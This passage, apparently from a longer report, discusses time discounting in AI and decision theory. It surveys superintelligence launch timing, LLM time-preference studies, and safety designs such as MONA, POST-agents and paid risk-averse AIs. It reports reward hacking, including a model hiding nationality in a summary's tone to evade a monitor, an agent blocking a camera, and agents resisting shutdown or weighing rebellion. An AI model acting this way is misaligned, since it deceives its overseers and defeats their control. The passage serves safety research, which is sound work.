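In his next models, safety research gradually lowers the risk, so people can gain by waiting. Launching becomes the best choice once the risk has fallen to

x = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + δ)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, and δ is the rate of pure time preference. If the technology in the table is superintelligence, r is 0.069 and, without discounting, the threshold is 26 per cent. The initial risk of 20 per cent is below that, so launching at once is best for existing people, whereas the undiscounted agent that cares about settlement would wait 260 years. During a year's wait, about 2.5 per cent of existing people die, but the reachable universe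 shrinks by only one part in 5 billion.

Discounting makes the people in this model more willing to wait. At a δ of 3 per cent, Bostrom's middle value, the threshold falls to 19.5 per cent and they wait about four months. Discounting shrinks the benefit of a successful launch, which is mainly extra centuries of life, but leaves the danger of dying at the launch with nearly its full weight.

The effect reverses if superintelligence also makes life much better. If each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year before it, raising δ from zero to 3 per cent raises the threshold from 26 to 32 per cent, because delay postpones better years that could start at once. In this example the reversal happens when life after the launch is more than about a third better. The settlement agent is an extreme case, since it gives no value to the years before expansion starts.

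Bostrom also considers the case where extra years add less value to a life that is already long. Using a curvature taken from health economics, he finds that people should wait somewhat longer. His utility function flattens but has no upper bound. A bound low enough to take effect within a few decades would favour caution much more strongly.

He expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have a system ready to deploy, because they can then test the system itself. His models often recommend pausing for some months or a few years at that stage, advice he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a pause could last too long. A hyperbolic discounter might put off the launch each time the date arrived. Even consistent decision-makers could postpone it forever if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to gain from waiting.

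Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out possible future generations, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In the forum version, he adds that the matching analysis for future generations might never get done. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. In the worked example, leaving out future generations changes the best wait from 260 years to none.

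### Spending resources now or in a colder universe

A patient civilization that has reached other stars may have a physical reason to wait before using their energy. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature of its surroundings. Radiation left over from the early universe now keeps empty space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, that temperature will fall to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years and then stay there.

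Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, conclude that a joule could eventually power 10³⁰ times as much computation as it does today. A civilization that wants as much computation as possible should therefore collect resources early and leave them unused for more than a trillion years. They call this aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot season, and suggest that it may explain why we see no aliens. In earlier work that supports the collecting stage, Armstrong and Sandberg argued that one solar system has enough resources to send probes to a sizeable part of the visible universe, and that a civilization that starts earlier can reach a larger volume.

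Aestivation suits only an extremely patient agent. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is an average growth rate of about 5 parts in 100 billion a year, so an agent with a higher discount rate does better by using its energy now. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the same gain is worth waiting for only if it arrives within about 6,900 years.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that advanced civilizations would probably discount very little, because they would have reduced most threats to their survival and because impatient civilizations would rarely start projects lasting millions of years. A civilization could also hibernate and measure time by its own experience, so that even an impatient one would experience the wait as almost instantaneous. The designer of an AI similarly has to choose whether the discount factor γ applies to each step of the AI's operation or to each calendar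 year. An AI that discounts per step could switch itself off for a trillion years with almost no loss of score, while one that discounts per calendar year could not. If the AI looks after people who stay awake during the pause, discounting per step would leave out everything that happens to them in that time.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical argument. Landauer's principle makes erasing a bit take more energy today than in a colder future only if the computer has to release its heat into the background radiation. But the present universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure and leave the disorder in the cold one. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects are from reaching the same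 temperature, not on the temperature of space.

On this account, a civilization that computes without waste loses nothing by doing so now. It has a reason to wait only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the differences within that matter. Bennett and colleagues accept that, in a simplified model, waiting would then greatly increase the remaining computation, though they doubt this would hold in a more realistic one. They add that the cooling of space is a further reason to take control of matter early, even matter that has no other use.

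Their objection is convincing against aestivation as a general strategy, but patient and impatient agents would still behave very differently. An undiscounted agent that only wants the largest total can spend its stock at any time, while a discounting agent prefers to spend it early. With the fishery agent's logarithmic reward, a γ of 0.99 per year and a stock that doesn't regrow, the discounting agent would have about 1/23,000 of its stock left after 1,000 years.

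## Do trained AI systems discount the future?

An agent that plans by calculation follows whatever discount factor, γ, its designer writes into the objective. Reinforcement learning uses γ to calculate adjustments to a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but the trained network may behave as if it had a different discount factor, or none. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out how much weight a trained system gives to later outcomes.

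### What γ does during training

A designer may lower γ because data are scarce. Temporal-difference learning methods correct each estimate of value using the next one. For several of these methods, *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages the system from fitting accidents in a small sample. How well this works depends partly on the size and distribution of the data. A designer who lowers γ for this reason does so only to improve performance on the original task.

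Many programs do not maximise the discounted sum of rewards even when their code contains a discount factor γ. Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters in the direction that should raise the expected return. If the return is discounted from the start of the task, the exact calculation multiplies the adjustment for an action at step t by γᵗ. Most modern methods omit this factor because learning is then more stable and less noisy, as *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) explains. They still use γ to discount the rewards that follow each action, but they give late actions the same weight as early ones. At γ = 0.99, the exact calculation would give an action at step 500 about 0.7 per cent of that weight.

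Leaving out the factor can reverse what an agent learns. Suppose an agent can't distinguish its situation at the start from its situation 100 steps later, so it has to learn one response for both. Response A earns a reward of 1 only at the start, and response B earns 2 only at the later step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted objective scores A at 1 and B at 0.73. The usual method leaves out the factor, so it compares a gain of 1 with a gain of 2 and trains the agent to choose B, which also has the higher undiscounted total.

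*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual policy gradient update as a biased approximation of the gradient of the undiscounted objective. It adds that the discounted objective rarely reflects what practitioners want from a task that has an end. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota, 2019) proves that the update need not be the gradient of any function, so the method may not be optimizing any objective. In one constructed case, exact updates push the agent towards the worst possible policy by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure.

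### Why language models usually train without a discount

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training them to predict text, developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, with each token as a step and each response as an episode. In many cases the only reward comes at the end, such as a score for a correct answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all frameworks for this training set the discount factor γ to 1, and *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also calls this common practice.

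*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that training a language model doesn't require a discount because every response ends, which keeps the sum of rewards finite. As a partial exception, it notes that some programs use a discount factor (γ) slightly below 1 when they estimate how much each token contributed to the result. This reduces variance, but the programs leave the final reward undiscounted.

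Because the steps in this setting are tokens, a γ of 1 means only that a correct answer receives the same reward after 3,000 tokens as after 300. It does not make a model impartial between generations. Events in the year 2100 affect the reward only if the grader accounts for them, so a plan that drains a town's aquifer could receive full marks from a grader that checks only the arithmetic. The sum of rewards also stops at the last token, so the objective has a finite horizon even though it has no discount.

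### When training does make a system hurry

Training with γ below 1 can change how a system behaves. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 0.999 per token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.05 after 3,000. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately discounts the reward for a correct answer by the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning, which makes the reasoning shorter. If γ is close enough to 1, maximizing this objective means maximizing accuracy first and using length only to choose between equally accurate policies, which is an application of Blackwell optimality.

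*GEM* (2025) describes a test in which a small language model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Models trained with a smaller γ finished in fewer turns, approaching the optimum, which *GEM* puts at about 5.6 turns and which requires halving the range with each guess. In this task, discounting later rewards more heavily led the models to learn a better strategy.

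Designers of agents that work over many turns sometimes discount rewards turn by turn, as *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does for agents that use software tools while they reason. *ProCredit* (2026) shows that when a turn leaves the task's state unchanged, it still delays every later reward by one turn and so multiplies it by the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, an agent that checks its work twice before submitting loses 19 per cent of the credit for the result, whether or not the checks were useful. In *ProCredit*'s experiments, discounting shortened the agents' work on tasks at all three levels of difficulty.

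These results are good evidence that a discount used in training can become a habit of the trained system, but they only measure that habit over turns and tokens. A model that has learned to finish a task quickly may still advise its user to wait ten years for a larger pension. An agent trained on a task where each step is a year, such as managing a fishery, would be more likely to learn to discount later years.

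### Money now or money later

Researchers usually measure the time preferences of trained language models by offering them hypothetical money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $1,250, the model gave money at that delay 0.8 times the weight of money now.

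The discount weights for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. As model size increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. For this analysis, Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve. They infer that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, because hyperbolic curves fall slowly at long delays.

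That inference depends on the curve's steepness as well as its shape. If a model treats $1,500 in a year as equal to $1,000 now, the equivalent amount in five years is $3,500 on a hyperbolic curve and about $7,600 on an exponential one, so five years of data can distinguish the curves. After 100 years, the hyperbolic weight would be 1/51 and the exponential weight less than a trillionth. But this model discounts money by a third in the first year, so it is hardly patient, and a century is 20 times the longest delay in the experiment.

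Choices about money also can't isolate pure time preference, because money received now can earn interest. A model that has learned ordinary financial advice would take $1,000 now over $1,010 in a year when banks pay 4 per cent, whatever weight it gave to later welfare.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They fitted the hyperbolic formula and found k below 0.005 per day for language models, three to eight times lower than the human rate of about 0.013. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth $72 today, and at 0.005 it is worth $87. The models are more patient than people, but even at an eighth of the human rate, the formula would value $100 in a year at $63 today, far less than any ordinary interest rate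 implies.

The results also depend on whether the model reasons step by step before answering. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues allowed this, a model with 4 billion parameters became more biased towards the present, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

Mazyaki and colleagues tested 12 models with much smaller sums. Each model saw eight questions offering 20 cents in four weeks or another sum sooner, and reported the first question at which it would choose to wait. The questions could measure discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so a model that fully obeyed instructions to be future-oriented and then present-oriented would have its discount factor differ by 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close. Both also chose later rewards when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster.

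GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented, and its answers to the same question varied widely. Mazeika and colleagues got a smooth curve from the same model's choices, but the two experiments used sums of different sizes and asked the question in different forms. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged out noise by combining many answers to each choice and reversing the order of the options. A smooth average can describe a model's choices over hundreds of questions but predict its next answer poorly.

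### Choices that no discount rate explains

A researcher can fit a discount rate to almost any set of choices, including those of a system that doesn't understand delay. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, avoided part of this problem by fitting a formula that allows for perverse results. The chance that a model chooses the later reward is

σ(b₀ + b_d × delay + b_p × premium)

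Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and the premium is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the earlier one. A model that discounts should have a negative b_d, because a longer delay makes waiting less attractive.

The fitted relationship for Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the opposite of discounting, with the model needing a smaller premium to wait longer. The version tested reasons before it answers, and in gambles with no delay it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. The larger Qwen3-8B needed larger premiums for longer delays, as a discounter should, but it discounted only weakly over short periods. Tak and colleagues did not estimate preferences for models that answer without reasoning, because those models often violated basic axioms of rational choice.

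Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a different failure in another version of Qwen3-4B, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. They offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. Some of the 960 prompts gave a deadline of one to five years, which only the first option could meet. On those prompts, the model still chose the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the larger sum. Without a deadline, the model's preference stayed the same when the order changed, so it would have looked reliable in a test that never mentioned one.

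The researchers gave the same test to 29 other models. Only models offered as commercial services, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, made coherent choices 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by following a simple two-way rule that broke down at longer horizons. But respecting a deadline is a matter of competence, and a model that does it perfectly could have any time preference.

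Two other experiments try to separate a model's ability to discount from its preferences. *EconEvals* (2025) has models choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and calculates the annual interest rate that best matches their choices. In additional runs, the prompt states the rate the user wants, to test whether the model can apply it. *LLM economicus?* (2024) estimates k only after checking that the value a model gives to money falls steadily with delay.

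### Changing the preference from inside

Researchers can also change a model's time preference without retraining it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced the preference in the 4-billion-parameter model to its middle and later layers. There, prompts that mentioned different periods formed clusters ordered from seconds to centuries. They calculated a direction that separated short-term from long-term answers and added it to the model's internal signals as it ran.

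At the most effective setting, the odds of a long-term answer were multiplied by 3.4, so even odds would become 3.4 to 1. Reversing the direction made short-term answers more likely. In open-ended writing, the model shifted between dealing with emergencies and discussing strategy. Adding the direction more strongly made the text worse. The researchers describe this evidence, which comes from one model and one financial task, as suggestive.

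*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) tested whether adding a direction to a model's activations changes its advice. The researchers derived the direction from general short-term and long-term answers, and it also shifted the advice models gave a user choosing between a sum now and a larger one later. They multiplied both sums by the same factor in different prompts to separate the effect of the ratio from that of the dollar amounts.

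Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that developers should set a model's time preference explicitly instead of letting it emerge from training. Their results show that this may be technically possible, but developers would still have to decide which preference to set.

### Lives, generations and numbers of people

All of these measurements of discounting use money, and the longest delay is 50 years, in *LLM economicus?*. They show little about how much weight a model would give to people who live centuries from now. A model that discounts money steeply may still give equal weight to present and future lives.

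Some studies examine long-term interests more generally. In *Right vs. Right* (2024), models facing moral dilemmas favoured the long-term interest over the short-term one in about 84 per cent of cases. But both interests may belong to the same person, as when someone decides whether to save. Leading models also gave the same answer to different wordings of a question only 60 to 80 per cent of the time. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) has models score policies, such as a higher minimum wage, separately for each five-year period, but stops at 30 years.

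*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about future generations. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories in which one character defends a moral position to another. Some of these characters prioritize protecting future generations, and others prioritize helping people alive today. Each has an incidental link to a university, such as a Yale sweatshirt. In one set of stories, the future-focused characters come from elite universities and the present-focused ones from less prestigious ones. A second set reverses this, and a third assigns the universities at random. The researchers then asked the model open questions about moral priorities and had it choose between fictional charities.

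| Version of GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers to open questions | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the stories | 25.2 per cent | 16.3 per cent |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5 per cent | 69.2 per cent |
| Elite characters future-focused | 54.8 per cent | 71.8 per cent |
| Elite characters present-focused | 21.1 per cent | 44.8 per cent |

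The model tended to adopt the elite characters' position. The researchers attribute this to those characters' resemblance to the assistant that GPT-4.1 has learned to play. None of this involved a discount factor, so a model can absorb a view about future generations from its training text alone.

The table also shows how unstable such a view can be and how much the apparent effect of training can depend on the measure. Stories with randomly assigned universities barely changed the open answers, but they raised the probability of choosing the future-focused charity from 16 to 69 per cent. *Story Imprinting* notes that neutral stories caused similar shifts in other experiments.

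A model can also choose the charity that helps people now without giving later people less weight. One present-focused character argues that claims about hypothetical future populations pile "uncertainty on uncertainty", which is a reason to discount for probability. Frederick's survey question about two deaths a century apart leaves less room for such doubts, and researchers could ask a model the same question.

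On population size, the nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of goods, including human lives in various countries, and fitted the formula

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number. It often fitted very well. On this curve every tenfold increase in lives adds the same utility, so each extra life adds less than the one before, although utility has no maximum.

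A flattening utility curve doesn't establish that the models hold anything like a variable-value view. Mazeika and colleagues infer utilities from how consistently a model prefers one option to another. A model that always prefers 20 lives to 10, but chooses inconsistently between 1,020 and 1,010, would produce a flattening curve even if it valued every life equally and was only imprecise about large numbers. The curve also ranks outcomes as the total view does when no risk is involved, just as a bounded total would.

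Testing models on gambles would help to distinguish these explanations. If the logarithmic curve described how a model handles risk, the model would be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 100 or 10,000. A risk-neutral model that valued every life equally would choose the coin toss, because it saves about five times as many people on average.

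## Do AIs built to be short-sighted or easily satisfied neglect the long term?

Some safety researchers want AI systems to have short horizons or easily satisfied goals. Almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help it achieve more later. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its future rewards are worth 99 now, so it would give up as much as 99 now to prevent a certain shutdown. With γ = 0.5 it would give up at most 1, and with γ = 0 it would give up nothing.

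An agent with γ = 0 is an extreme case of myopia, which means giving no weight to consequences beyond the current step, episode or task. A low upper bound on an agent's utility has a similar effect, since an agent that can get nearly everything it wants from a small, safe payment has little reason to fight for more. But such agents may manage forests, power grids or research programmes whose effects last for centuries. Whether they would neglect those effects depends on what the design limits.

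### Training one step at a time

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to earn high rewards in ways its designers would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. A hack that takes several steps is especially hard to catch, because an early step that looks harmless can spoil the evaluation of a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind that is meant to prevent this. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent maximises only

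r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer can be a person, a program or another AI. Nothing that happens afterwards changes the reward for the step, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating later events. It can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps looked worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

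Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tests, using the same rewards for both. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for correct test cases, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy test cases and then code that passed them but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training, but its code did better on the held-back tests.

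In another test, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and with ordinary training the model learned to hide it in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the finances more sceptically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and its decisions stayed the same when the nationality changed.

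The remaining test used a simple grid, where an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it saw a box go in. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera with a box and then put both boxes in the hole, while agents that optimised one step at a time did not. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates, agents had to optimise over more steps to do the task well.

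These results show that one-step training removes the incentive for a particular kind of cheating. They provide little evidence about long-term planning, since two of the tests lasted only two steps and the third was a toy problem. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step or remove goals that a model picked up from other training.

A designer who uses MONA gives up any good plan that the overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. AlphaGo would probably never have learned that move under MONA. For this reason, and because reward hacking is still fairly easy to detect, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems.

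### Indifference to the date of shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a design that limits an agent's preferences. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. A POST-agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but has no preference between lives of different lengths and picks between them at random. Improving one of them, however much, doesn't change this.

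In practice an agent never chooses a length outright, because every action leaves some chance of many different lengths. Thornley proves, given further assumptions about how competent agents behave, that a POST-agent will never give up anything to make one length more likely than another. In his example, a misaligned agent wants only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a second step, where it makes 2 more. If it resists, it makes none at the first step but has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the second. An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2.

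The POST-agent compares the two actions separately for each length of life. If its life ends after one step, it makes 1 paperclip by allowing shutdown and none by resisting. If its life lasts two steps, it makes 3 by allowing shutdown and 2 by resisting. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so it doesn't resist.

A POST-agent ignores its own influence on how long it runs, but it still takes the future into account. In a stronger version of the design, the agent maximises expected utility while treating the probability of each run length as fixed. If it can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next step, it chooses the $3, because the larger sum outweighs the risk that it is shut down first. The designer also decides how much weight each length gets. If utility adds up over the steps and the designer makes the agent act as if it always had a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at the next step,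 the agent maximises a discounted sum with γ = 0.99.

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown does nothing to make it less likely, just as an agent whose γ stands for extinction risk does nothing to reduce that risk, but here the indifference is deliberate. The designer must distinguish shutdown from other dangers. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. A disaster that destroys the agent without the signal then doesn't count as shutdown, so the agent can still give something up to prevent it. His example is a rubbish-collecting robot that waits for the road to clear before it crosses.

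Thornley compares POST to the philosopher Ralf Bader's view that we can compare populations of the same size but not of different sizes. The resemblance is only formal, because POST concerns the length of the agent's own life. A POST-agent could rank populations of every size by total welfare, as long as its own life was equally long in each outcome it compared.

The drawback of the design is a kind of recklessness. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working, with a 99 per cent chance of staying in service and earning $100 more. Or it can steal $2, after which its owners will almost certainly switch it off, leaving a 1 per cent chance of the extra $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But the agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more if it is switched off and $1 more if it stays in service. Thornley replies that people can switch the agent off and retrain it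 not to steal. This is a good answer for mistakes that people can undo, but an agent managing an old forest could destroy in a week what takes centuries to regrow.

His proof also leaves some gaps. A POST-agent might build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown only if good news arrives, because this raises the average value of the lives that last longest. Thornley thinks such cases will rarely matter, since making these arrangements uses resources and the agent has no reason to resist once the news has arrived. The tests he cites used only simple agents.

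In Thornley's examples, the agent counts only what happens before its shutdown. A forest manager like this would have no reason to leave trees standing when it shuts down, so it would run down the forest, as any agent with an uncertain end date does. POST does not require an agent to ignore what happens after its shutdown. The agent can have almost any preferences among lives of equal length, including a preference for leaving the forest in good condition, but the designer has to build that preference in.

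### A bound on the AI's own wealth

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation, applies a bounded utility function to money:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's own wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. Suppose a misaligned AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of giving it control of everything and will otherwise leave it with nothing. Utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Its developers offer it x dollars for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will pay. Cooperation is better if

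0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20, so an offer of $394 is enough. At the same odds, an AI that valued wealth in proportion to the amount would want 98 per cent of everything. If the bounded AI were 90 per cent sure of payment, $82 would be enough. If it were less sure of payment than of a successful rebellion, no sum would be enough. Forethought accepts that the method will fail for an AI that is nearly certain of winning.

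The AI also has little to gain for itself from the distant future. However rich it already is, the next $400 provides 98 per cent of the utility it could still gain. Forethought calculates that a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth $394 to an AI that discounts later pay at 10 per cent a year, but recommends paying much more than this minimum. At $10 a day, the AI would earn $400 in 40 days.

The exact scale matters less than one might expect. Forethought also considers an AI whose scale is 10,000 times larger. This AI would be almost indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a coin toss for $2,001, yet about $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation. But if the scale is too small, an AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than work for a larger but less certain wage.

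The AI's utility depends on w, its own money, and not on the number of people or their welfare, so it is not by itself a view about how many people should exist. How the AI treats people depends partly on how its employer pays it. Suppose it receives $51 for saving 100 lives and $161 for saving 200, which give it utilities of 0.4 and 0.8. It is then indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin toss between saving 200 and saving nobody, as the total view requires. If it received a flat $51 for every 100 lives, it would choose the certain 100. Forethought compares the first scheme to the bonuses that hedge funds design so that cautious traders will take risks with the fund's money.

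The bound on utility still limits these payments. On the first pay scale, saving 250 people would have to give the AI a utility of 1, which no payment can provide. An employer who wants the AI to treat every life equally must therefore decide in advance the largest number of people it might save, and set the payments so that saving that many brings a utility below 1.

The bound can also spread from money to welfare. Forethought conjectures that training an AI to be cautious about resources will shape its underlying goals, since resources are useful for almost any goal. If the AI cared only about human welfare, and each dollar bought the same amount of it, the bound would apply to total welfare. Such an AI might refuse very good plans that carried a tiny risk of a terrible future, or even try to make humanity extinct to rule out that future. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine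 this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

### Can a cheaply paid AI do useful work?

An AI that gets less utility from each extra dollar might stop trying as it gets richer. Forethought replies that the utility function describes only how the AI chooses between gambles, not how hard it will work. People slow down when they are rich because they dislike effort, and developers could train an AI to work equally hard at any level of wealth. This is plausible, but training would then have to produce that property too.

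Payment might even make a misaligned AI more useful. If completing a piece of safety research would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent, Forethought calculates that a payment of $1.99 would make the work worthwhile for the bounded AI. An AI that valued wealth in proportion to its amount would want almost 2 per cent of the universe.

The problem is harder when the employer can't tell good work from bad, because an AI that works only for pay has no reason to do more than its employer can check. Forethought suggests audits, debates between AIs, and payment delayed until people can judge the results. If the AI discounts at 10 per cent a year, a five-year delay would raise the necessary payment from $394 to about $633.

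At the same discount rate, the payment would have to be about $5.4 million for results that take a century to judge, and about $75 billion for two centuries. The AI would also have to believe that someone would still be there to pay. Deferred payment therefore works for software or safety research that people can assess within a few years, but hardly for choosing a nuclear waste site. An AI that cared about the site itself would not need the payment.

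Training may also not produce this caution reliably. Developers can offer an AI small real gambles, but can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports that in early experiments, the caution language models learned with small sums carried over substantially but imperfectly to enormous ones.

### The overseer's horizon

If a short-sighted agent manages something that lasts for centuries, whoever judges its work can take the long term into account. Suppose an agent that looks only one year ahead manages the first fishery described earlier, whose stock grows by 5 per cent a year. Its reward is the logarithm of this year's catch plus the judge's approval, which equals A times the logarithm of the stock left in the water. The agent then does best by catching 1/(1 + A) of the stock.

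| What the overseer looks at | A | Share of the stock taken each year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year only | 0 | all | no fish after the first year |
| Ten years | 9 | a tenth | stock shrinks by 5.5 per cent a year |
| Twenty-one years | 20 | a twenty-first | stock lasts for ever |

The agent has the same one-year horizon in every row, and the fish survive only if the overseer looks far enough ahead. A short horizon therefore makes the agent as patient as the overseer who approves its actions, and doesn't cause neglect by itself. But the overseer may not be very patient. An official who followed the British 125-year limit would approve nothing for the sake of benefits beyond that limit, and an overseer who shared the preferences of Cropper's median respondent would strongly favour saving lives now.

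Overseers also have to forecast well. In the grid test, when the overseer's estimates were poor, agents had to optimise further ahead, which made them more likely to block the camera. An overseer's estimates of a forest's condition in 200 years would be very poor. But ordinary reinforcement learning has no advantage at that distance, since nobody can wait 200 years to see the reward. A designer could train the agent in a simulation, but the simulation would depend on the same forecasts. MONA's disadvantage is therefore largest where people can observe results within days or years, and much smaller over centuries.

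Approving plans based on how they turn out would also defeat the method. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan test with the measured result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the model again learned to hide the nationality in its summaries. Approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good beforehand, so the overseer of a forest must judge from general knowledge, including what happened to forests that other people planted.

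Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers who lack that knowledge ask a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. They warn that these delegates' interests may differ from the overseer's. In the loan test, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the trick.

A market would also work poorly for distant events. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a promise of $1 in 100 years is worth about 2 cents today, so a trader who knows that a forest will die by then earns little by betting on it. A research team is better for long-term questions because it doesn't have to wait for a bet to pay off, but it still needs a client who asks about the next century and pays for the answer.

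### Agents that work for longer

Developers are training agents for longer tasks. Language models usually train without a discount, so every step in a task is rewarded according to the final result, which MONA is designed to avoid. Under MONA, an agent that takes 2,000 steps would need an approval for each of them. Longer steps would require fewer approvals but leave more room for reward hacking within each one.

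Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent optimises over a fixed number of steps and relies on the overseer's approval for anything later. In the grid test, longer windows tended to improve performance but also led the agent to hack the reward more often. As tasks get longer, a developer who uses MONA has to accept either a greater loss of performance or more reward hacking. Forethought expects companies to want AIs that run businesses and make scientific discoveries, and thinks these AIs will probably need to care about what happens beyond the immediate future.

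POST and risk aversion fit long-term work more easily, because neither shortens the period over which an agent can plan. A POST-agent can make investments that take decades to pay off. Forethought describes teaching risk aversion during ordinary training by paying the AI according to the rewards it earns, with a payment formula that ensures the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility. POST and risk aversion both leave the agent's other goals in place, so a developer who wants it to care for a forest has to train that goal successfully, whereas under MONA the developer has to find overseers who care about the forest and understand it.

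A developer who chooses any of these designs also gives up an AI that could protect the forest from its owners. A POST-agent would let a later government switch it off and cut down the trees. An AI that works for wages might cut them down itself if its instructions changed, and one trained with MONA would learn to do so if its overseers approved. A far-sighted agent that resisted shutdown could save the trees, but it would also resist attempts by the people affected to correct its designers' mistakes.

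## Could these choices fix a civilization's attitude to population size?

An AI objective that gives too little weight to late or additional people does limited harm while someone can still rewrite it. The harm would be much greater under lock-in, a state in which a society's values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. The argument that a discount factor, a horizon or a bound could lead to lock-in needs four claims:

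1. Some AI system's objective puts a particular weight on late or numerous people.
2. The system pursues that objective faithfully.
3. The system gains wide influence.
4. The system, or whatever replaces it, preserves the objective.

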